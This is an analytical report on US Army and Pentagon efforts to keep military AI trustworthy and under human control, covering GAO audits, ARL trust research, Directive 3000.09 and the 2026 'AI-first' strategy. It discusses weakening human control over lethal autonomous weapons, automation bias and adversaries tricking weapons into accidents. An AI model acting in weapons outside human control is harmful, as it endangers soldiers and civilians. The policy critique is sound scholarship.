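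The centre's position in 2026 is unclear. The latest official description of its work seems to date from August 2025, when Joseph Welch, a senior Futures Command official, presented it as central to teaching AI skills across the Army (FedTech, 2025). Two months later the Army merged Futures Command, the centre's parent, into a new Transformation and Training Command, according to *Army Futures Command, TRADOC Merge to Form T2COM* (Edwards, 2025). A call for research proposals listed on DEFTECH, a North Carolina government site, had a closing date of 31 July 2026, but the listing goes back to 2024, so it shows only that the centre once planned to fund research until then. The Army does not appear to have announced the centre's closure or explained what has become of its ethics work.

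### From five principles to 64 tasks

The principles are too general to put directly into a contract, so the department planned several steps for applying them to a programme. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes these steps.

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set six priorities, or "tenets", for Responsible AI. One tenet, warfighter trust, calls for training, testing and monitoring that give soldiers good grounds to rely on a system. In 2022 a plan called the Pathway divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to different parts of the department. The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer supplies the guidance and tools. The Army and the other services do most of the remaining work and have to find the people and resources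 for it.

For the traceable principle to make any difference to the Army's vehicle recogniser, for example, someone has to write into the programme a requirement that the developer supply a record of the training images. Someone else has to check the record, and an official must be willing to hold the software back if it is missing. The department has made a toolkit to help staff with this kind of work at each stage. As of September 2025, CDAO's *Responsible AI* page carried a pledge that the department would not develop or deploy AI inconsistent with the principles.

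Programmes can miss even the first step, according to a GAO survey in which the Army and nine other military organisations each answered for one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents in four of the ten cases said no requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. In three cases, they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The article gives only totals, so readers cannot tell how the Army answered. Ten cases also cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher.

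AI bought from a company is also harder to audit, because a service can't examine records that the seller withholds. An Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

The department has also left much of its own share of the work undone. In April 2026, four years into the Pathway, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete. The council where the services were supposed to work out common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations said they ran into problems during that time that collaboration could have eased. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*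 (2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during the office's restructuring.

### The Army's unpublished strategy

The Army planned to do its part through a Responsible AI Strategy. Barnes, by then the AI Integration Center's chief AI ethics officer, described it in 2024 in DefenseScoop's *Army strategizes to promote ‘responsible AI’ adoption*. It had four lines of effort:

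- **Workforce.** Decide what everyone "from the youngest private up to the secretary" needs to know about AI.
- **Collaboration.** Work more productively with the rest of government, universities and industry.
- **Governance.** Possibly create a Responsible AI Board, although its place in the Army's leadership was undecided.
- **Measurement.** Turn existing principles into metrics for judging the Army's uses of AI, and develop better risk assessments.

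The last of these would have supplied what Stephen Russell of ARL had thought was missing in 2020, namely quantitative controls.

Barnes also said that the strategy "probably won't ever be published", at least as a separate document, and the Army does not seem to have published it since. He wanted its contents included in the next version of the Army's general AI strategy and in ordinary processes, because he thought responsible AI "becomes an afterthought" when it is kept separate, as Matty had warned five years earlier.

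This is a sensible reason, since a programme manager can easily ignore a separate ethics document. But without one, outsiders have no text to check the Army against. They can't tell whether the board exists, which metrics the Army chose, or whether any programme has ever failed one.

### Measuring soldiers' trust in armed robots

The most detailed public attempt to produce such a metric came from the Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at the Army's DEVCOM Armaments Center in New Jersey, a sister organisation of ARL. The laboratory took on the weapons work of the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Defense Department set up in 2023 with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. CaTE looks for ways to assure that AI systems are trustworthy, with particular attention to how people and machines interact. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa,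 Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes what the laboratory did.

Researchers had validated several questionnaires about trust in automation, but mainly on civilians and on young personnel with little experience of soldiering. Mezzacappa and colleagues wanted questions about combat. With advice from a major and a sergeant first class, they asked soldiers to compare an AI system with a "battle buddy" and say whether the system would stay concealed, avoid killing soldiers on its own side, provide covering fire, guard a flank, and carry out an order to kill without constant supervision. Some questions used a five-point scale, and others were true-or-false or short-answer.

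The team collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events. The machines were mainly small armed drones and four-legged robots.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Played two attacks with no robots, then with the armed robots expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Live drone demonstration | 10 | Handled and watched four drone systems over two days and heard explanations of their failures |
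| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated lethal drone and armed quadruped while researchers measured performance and reliance |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks; 11 of them, from one platoon, used a lethal drone |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a quadruped and AI planning tools in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones and 6 trained with an armed quadruped |

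The live-fire event had the best design for studying calibrated trust. The researchers split the drone operators into three groups, each with a drone meant to succeed to a different degree. If trust is well calibrated, soldiers with a less successful drone should trust it less. But the exercise ended early because all three drones broke. The quadruped also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers managed to zero its weapon (align the sights with where the rounds land) and complete a round of practice.

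Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones "an important data point" on trust. That is fair, because equipment also breaks in war and soldiers remember it. But they report no trust scores, so we cannot tell whether trust fell afterwards, or whether it fell by the right amount.

They do report a test of the questionnaire, using factor analysis. This method looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in the same way, on the assumption that each group reflects something they have in common. If the questionnaire measured trust cleanly, the groups should correspond to recognisable parts of trust. The researchers used answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the integration event, and extracted four factors:

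1. Whether the device follows the mission plan and works properly.
2. Whether it is negligent or dangerous.
3. How it compares with a soldier.
4. An "odd outcome", in which positively worded questions about trust counted negatively.

Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once, and plan to improve later versions. The sample may also be part of the problem, because those three events included 67 soldiers in total, few for a factor analysis, and the soldiers were rating different machines in different settings.

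The team also collected evidence without questionnaires. Researchers lived alongside soldiers for a month around the force-on-force exercise, put body cameras on operators and audio recorders on commanders, and filmed them as they planned, fought and reviewed their missions. They were still analysing the recordings in 2025 and were relying on future funding to finish. The virtual environment also recorded behaviour, in the form of reliance, but those results have not appeared either. Behaviour may turn out to be a better measure than questionnaires, as it was in Mercado and colleagues' experiment on transparency.

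In April 2025 CaTE also published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, with an emphasis on operators' trust, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). A programme office can consult it on how to approach the problem, but the Armaments Center's study does not yet provide a questionnaire for showing officials at the senior review that soldiers' trust is well founded.

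### What the January 2026 strategy changed

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the whole department. In the six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), he calls for an "AI-first" force. He expects AI to redefine warfare within a decade and sees its military use as a race with adversaries. In his view the United States leads in computing power, private capital and data from two decades of operations, and must build on that lead. He also argues that forces learn by using AI in the field, collecting feedback within days and updating the software faster than an enemy can adapt. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

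The memorandum offers no evidence for that comparison. Patriot's history supports both sides, since the system was used against Scuds in 1991 but shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A general preference for speed does not show which case a new weapon will resemble.

The strategy requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It tells officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent reports is due to begin operating by October 2027, is part of the same effort to move faster.

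Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a literal reading the board might be able to waive parts of it. But the memorandum does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure under the Deputy Secretary. A general order to remove barriers probably does not replace that procedure, though the text doesn't rule it out.

The strategy also redefines Responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Contracts for AI services were to include the words "any lawful use" within 180 days, by early July. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns contractors that this will conflict with the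 safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common among AI companies. According to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), procurement officials received guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in October.

The strategy considerably changes the meaning of Responsible AI. Under the Pathway, it was a programme of work for making systems trustworthy in line with the five principles. In the strategy, the term mostly concerns which requests a model will answer or carry out. The law also requires less than the principles do. For example, a use of AI can be lawful even if nobody has kept records that an auditor could follow.

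Even so, the department has not publicly withdrawn or replaced the principles. The strategy does not mention them. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticises that omission but notes that the strategy does not explicitly rescind the department's preference for human control. The 2023 directive still requires AI in weapons to follow the principles. In October 2026, nine months after the strategy, GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles". NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, reinforces the governable principle by requiring AI to be controllable.

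The equitable principle is in the weakest position. In a speech on 12 January, Hegseth declared, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to *Hegseth vows to purge woke influences from military AI development* (2026). He was attacking diversity policies, but the principle concerns unintended bias, such as a vehicle recogniser working badly on types missing from its training images. The speech didn't repeal the principle, but a programme manager who heard it would have little reason to spend money on testing for bias.

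A more practical problem for the traceable and reliable principles is that 30 days is very little time to audit and test a new model that a company has built in private. The strategy leaves this conflict to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who must align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed that office the "Super Intelligence Office" and said its mission was unchanged, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

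## Whether outside reviewers think the research is enough for safe and controllable military AI

Few outside reviewers have examined ARL itself. The main one is the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government and have sent panels of scientists to the laboratory. Nearly all other commentary is about the Defense Department as a whole, with a little about the Army.

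### The quality of ARL's science

The National Academies planned eleven panels for 2022 to 2024, each covering one of ARL's competencies, so different experts reviewed the human-machine and robotics work about a year apart.

The human-machine panel spent three days at Aberdeen Proving Ground in November 2022. According to the National Academies' *2022 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024), ARL is "clearly in the lead, nationally if not internationally" in research on teams of people and machines. The panel admired ARL's attempts to measure trust and cohesion within a team. It also liked a simulator in which two crews perform coordinated tasks while analysts track their communication.

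The panel was less happy with the statistics. Some presenters had used tests that did not suit their data, and the panel doubted that ARL had enough in-house expertise in research design to make full use of its equipment. In the group that predicts human behaviour, nearly all the projects recreated real situations in a laboratory or a virtual world. The panel accepted this approach as a first step but warned that it would "eventually stifle progress".

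Two of the panel's comments on individual projects bear on human control. In one demonstration, a soldier using a gun supplied examples of targets to train recognition software. The panel noted that such methods assume good examples, and wanted researchers to consider soldiers who perform badly or deliberately feed in false data. It added that as automation spreads, people may lose the expertise they need to teach the machine. In another project, a player handled ten games of Tetris at once with help from an AI. The panel suggested studying when and why the player takes over from the AI, which an official judging a supervised weapon would also want to know about its operator.

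The panel also found that a new research area, on combining human and machine intelligence, did not seem to engage with current work on AI ethics. It called this "especially critical" because the area deals with the soundness of decisions and trust in them. But the panel conceded that this was hard to judge because the work had begun only 30 days earlier.

The robotics panel visited ARL in September 2023. The National Academies' *2023 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024) rates ARL's work on autonomous vehicles as equal to that of leading funding agencies. Four of the five planned demonstrations worked. The panel thought the main gaps were that some projects had not applied or considered the best published methods, and that projects that could have helped each other were not yet collaborating. It also found that explanation is "currently understudied at ARL". For instance,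 a vehicle that has been out of contact should be able to explain why it went silent.

Only some projects formally measured robustness, the ability to keep working despite damage, surprises or an enemy. One navigation project aimed to make robots more robust but reported how long their journeys took instead of measuring robustness. ARL's multi-robot demonstrations used only two robots, too few to show what goes wrong in a large team. The panel also warned that systems trained on synthetic data "could fail miserably" in the real world, and that few researchers had compared the two.

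The National Academies formally recommended that ARL consider field experiments with more robots and more people, and that it involve more specialists in cognitive science and human-robot interaction. The second recommendation is odd because another panel had just ranked ARL first in human-machine teaming. Most likely, these specialists work in a different part of ARL, since the robotics panel complained of "discipline-specific silos".

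Some evidence suggests that explanation matters less than the panel supposed. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a Defense Department experiment with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied a squad. People trusted it less when it made errors, and information about its reasoning did not restore their trust. In another study, a reliable robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust. However, these studies measured trust, and an explanation could help an operator spot a mistake without changing how much the operator trusts the robot.

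The National Academies' *2024 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2025) covered biotechnology, computing and networks, photonics and quantum science, and extreme materials, so it does not update either verdict. All of these panels assessed the scientific quality of the work ARL presented to them, as well as the staff and facilities. They did not assess whether the findings would let an official approve a weapon.

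### How much of the research concerns trust or safety

Even if the science is good, it could make up too small a share of the department's research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to measure that share from the public fiscal 2020 budget books of the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, the department's agency for high-risk research. It counted basic, applied and advanced research but not the later stages of development.

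| Research components related to | Total | Mentioning "trust" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 789 | 18 | 2.3% |
| AI | 287 | 11 | 3.8% |

Most of the AI research also counts as autonomy research, so the rows overlap and one cannot add them together.

The count is a rough guide at best. Budget books describe programmes briefly, and whether or not a description uses the word "trust" does not reliably show whether the programme studies it. The percentages are also not shares of money, because components can differ in size. Konaev and colleagues point out that many descriptions use related words such as "reliability", "assurance" and "explainability", which matter to trust but do not mean the same thing. DARPA, for example, had a programme to protect AI against deception, which is clearly safety research.

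A wider search, reported in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), similarly found that most programmes on autonomy and AI did not mention any safety attributes, including robustness, reliability and traceability. This is the more worrying result because it does not depend on one word. However, the budget books predate the AI ethical principles and the centre that the department founded in 2023 to measure calibrated trust. The figures also cannot be used to compare ARL with other laboratories.

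CSET offers two explanations for the gap. Trust is hard to measure, so the military prefers to fund engineering that makes machines more dependable. Academic research is also thin, since most of it concerns older automation that follows fixed rules. CSET considers the engineering necessary but not sufficient. An experiment with 25 pilots in a flight simulator illustrates why. When an automated warning falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. The pilots also missed 55% of the errors that the automation did not flag, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice failures.

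In 2024 Lauren Kahn and two CSET colleagues asked how far an organisation can cause or prevent such automation bias. They compared the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system for ships, which can also fire automatically. They attributed much of the difference to doctrine and training. The Army had encouraged its crews to rely on Patriot's automatic mode, as Hawley had found, while the Navy kept Aegis under closer human control.

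The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Two systems with different missions are also a weak basis for a general rule. Still, the comparison suggests that funding laboratory research will achieve little if a service trains its crews badly.

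### Whether trust is the right aim

Heather Roff and David Danks, who study the ethics of military technology, doubted in a 2018 article that soldiers have any way to develop the right kind of trust in autonomous weapons. People trust a tool because it behaves predictably, but they trust a comrade because they know what that person values and believes, so they can rely on that person even in situations new to both.

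Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon will be too unpredictable in the changing conditions of war for soldiers to trust it as a tool. Soldiers would have to know it as they know a comrade, but the way the military buys, trains with and deploys weapons gives them no chance to do so. Roff and Danks want those practices to change. The problem is worse if the weapon keeps learning. Konaev and colleagues quote Roff and Danks's remark that the battlefield is "a dangerous place to be figuring out the preferences and values" of such a weapon.

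This argument is about autonomous weapons in general, but it challenges much of ARL's work because calibrated trust is closer to trust in a tool. It does not rule out calibrated trust altogether. People can sensibly rely on a weather forecast without being able to predict the weather themselves, if they know how often the forecast is wrong. A soldier likewise needs to know how often a weapon errs in given conditions and to recognise when those conditions have changed. The directive's limits on time and area help because they can keep a weapon close to its test conditions.

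Roff and Danks have a stronger argument once a weapon leaves those conditions, and an enemy will try to make that happen. They are also right about learning, because if software changes in the field, an error rate measured before the change applies to a different version of the weapon. ARL's research on robots that learn from soldiers' corrections could run into this problem.

Trusting a machine like a comrade can be dangerous. In the robotic mule experiments, people attributed more human qualities to the mule when it was reliable, and rated it more likeable and intelligent. Soldiers might therefore see a machine do one task well and trust it with another that it does badly.

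In an ARL study that CSET cites, researchers sorted people into four groups by demographics, personality, response to uncertainty and first impressions of automation, then watched their faces during automated driving. The groups reacted differently, and the researchers concluded that one measure of trust calibration may not suit everyone. A programme office that reported only an average trust score could miss the operators most likely to trust automation too much.

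### Whether the rules have any force

In February 2019 the Army invited companies to discuss the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), which was supposed to help crews of ground combat vehicles find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than they could by hand. The project belonged to the Army's night vision laboratory, not to ARL. After Quartz reported that the Army wanted to turn tanks into AI-powered killing machines, the Army revised its notice to say that the work remained subject to the directive and did not change the department's policy. Officials said ATLAS would find and aim at targets but a soldier would decide whether to fire.

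The directive already applied to ATLAS, so the revision created no new duty. It shows that the Army wanted the public to know it accepted the rules, but not whether engineers were designing the system to meet them. It is harder to know how much judgment a soldier can exercise when a system meant to save time has already chosen a target and aimed. Giving the soldier the final decision may not be enough, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had the final decision too.

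The Army AI Task Force at Carnegie Mellon drew criticism in the same month. *The Army launched its new AI task force* (Britzky, 2019) quotes Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who warned that things "are going to get out of hand" without explicit guidelines and wanted to prevent the development of weapons that lack "significant human control". Carnegie Mellon's president, Farnam Jahanian, replied in effect that the university was a good place to discuss the ethics of military AI. Army Secretary Mark Esper said that many countries would develop the technology whatever the international community said.

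Neither reply addressed Wareham's point. The department's 2012 directive already provided explicit guidelines, and the department adopted its AI ethical principles a year after Wareham's warning, but both allow the weapons that Wareham wanted to prevent. The warning is best read as an objection to the policy itself. The task force's first projects, which included disaster relief and maintenance, gave little cause for alarm.

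Outsiders also cannot tell whether the department's senior review ever stops a weapon. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly refused to say whether any weapon had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The department replied that the directive ensures it can field such weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law", and that it could not comment on particular systems. One official said that the new version's rigour "is being put into practice" but that the details were classified.

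DefenseScoop got no explicit reason for the silence about how many weapons have been reviewed, approved and rejected. Secrecy about a particular weapon is easy to defend because an enemy could use the details, but it is harder to see what an enemy would learn from the totals. The 2019 answer is also ambiguous, because the Army and the other services may have had no weapons that needed review, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted. Congress now receives annual reports, so legislators may know more than the public does.

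The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth asking whether the department had analysed how a hurried rewrite might endanger US troops. His argument is strategic as well as humanitarian. If an American weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an accident.

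Gallego asked the department six questions, including whether it had assessed this threat, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. These questions are more useful than a general demand for caution because the department could answer most of them with a document or a number.

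The memorandum's defenders could reply that it requires AI to be reliable and controllable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum also keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability. The article expects the new directive to relax the rules only for non-lethal or lower-risk uses while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". That forecast is too reassuring, because the 2023 directive has no general requirement for a human in the loop.

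### What the rules should cover, and the cost of delay

The rewrite also started an argument about what counts as a weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that officials still picture a drone or a missile when they apply the directive. In Ukraine, drones fly about 80% of strike missions, and software increasingly coordinates them. CSIS expects such software will soon choose targets and assign weapons to them without an operator. It wants the definition to include any "agent" that can select and engage targets, whether it runs inside a munition or on a command network.

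Tan, writing in Just Security, thinks the existing definitions need clarifying rather than replacing. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. An operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, Tan says, the link to the original human judgment is arguably broken, and it becomes uncertain whether the commander is responsible for an unlawful strike.

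The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Tan also wants the update to deal with AI agents and networks of connected weapons. CSIS has identified the larger gap. If command software picks the target and a simple missile flies to it, reviewing only the missile would leave out the important decision. But CSIS also suggests covering any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which goes too far because it could include a planning tool like the one ARL built on GPT-4, or an unarmed scout robot that labels vehicles. Reviewers would then have to assess a lot of software that changes every few weeks. A narrower rule could cover software that assigns a weapon to a target without an operator's decision.

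CSIS wants a wider definition, but it doesn't want the military to slow down. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every autonomous system it uses in Ukraine. Delay can also lead to American deaths. When a US F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. All of these people could have stayed out of danger if the F-15E had been unmanned. RAND researchers, cited by Konaev and colleagues, estimated that a supply convoy in which driverless trucks follow a crewed one would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk.

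These are good reasons to field robots sooner, but weaker reasons to loosen the rules on autonomous weapons. A driverless supply truck carries no weapon, so the directive does not apply to it. An unmanned aircraft can keep a crew out of danger while a remote operator still selects the targets. The convoy also creates a less obvious risk, CSET notes, because the remaining soldiers have more to watch and decide, and people under a heavy workload are more prone to automation bias.

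CSIS isn't entirely consistent about Russia either, describing it as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" but elsewhere saying that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest. The case for urgency is stronger where jamming cuts the link to the operator, because a remotely controlled drone is then useless and a more autonomous one might protect the troops who depend on it.

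CSIS recommends that the military start experimenting now in its own training and exercises, then study where the systems fail. The 2023 directive allows this because exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, and a weapon that requires senior review does not have to pass its first one until it is about to enter formal development.
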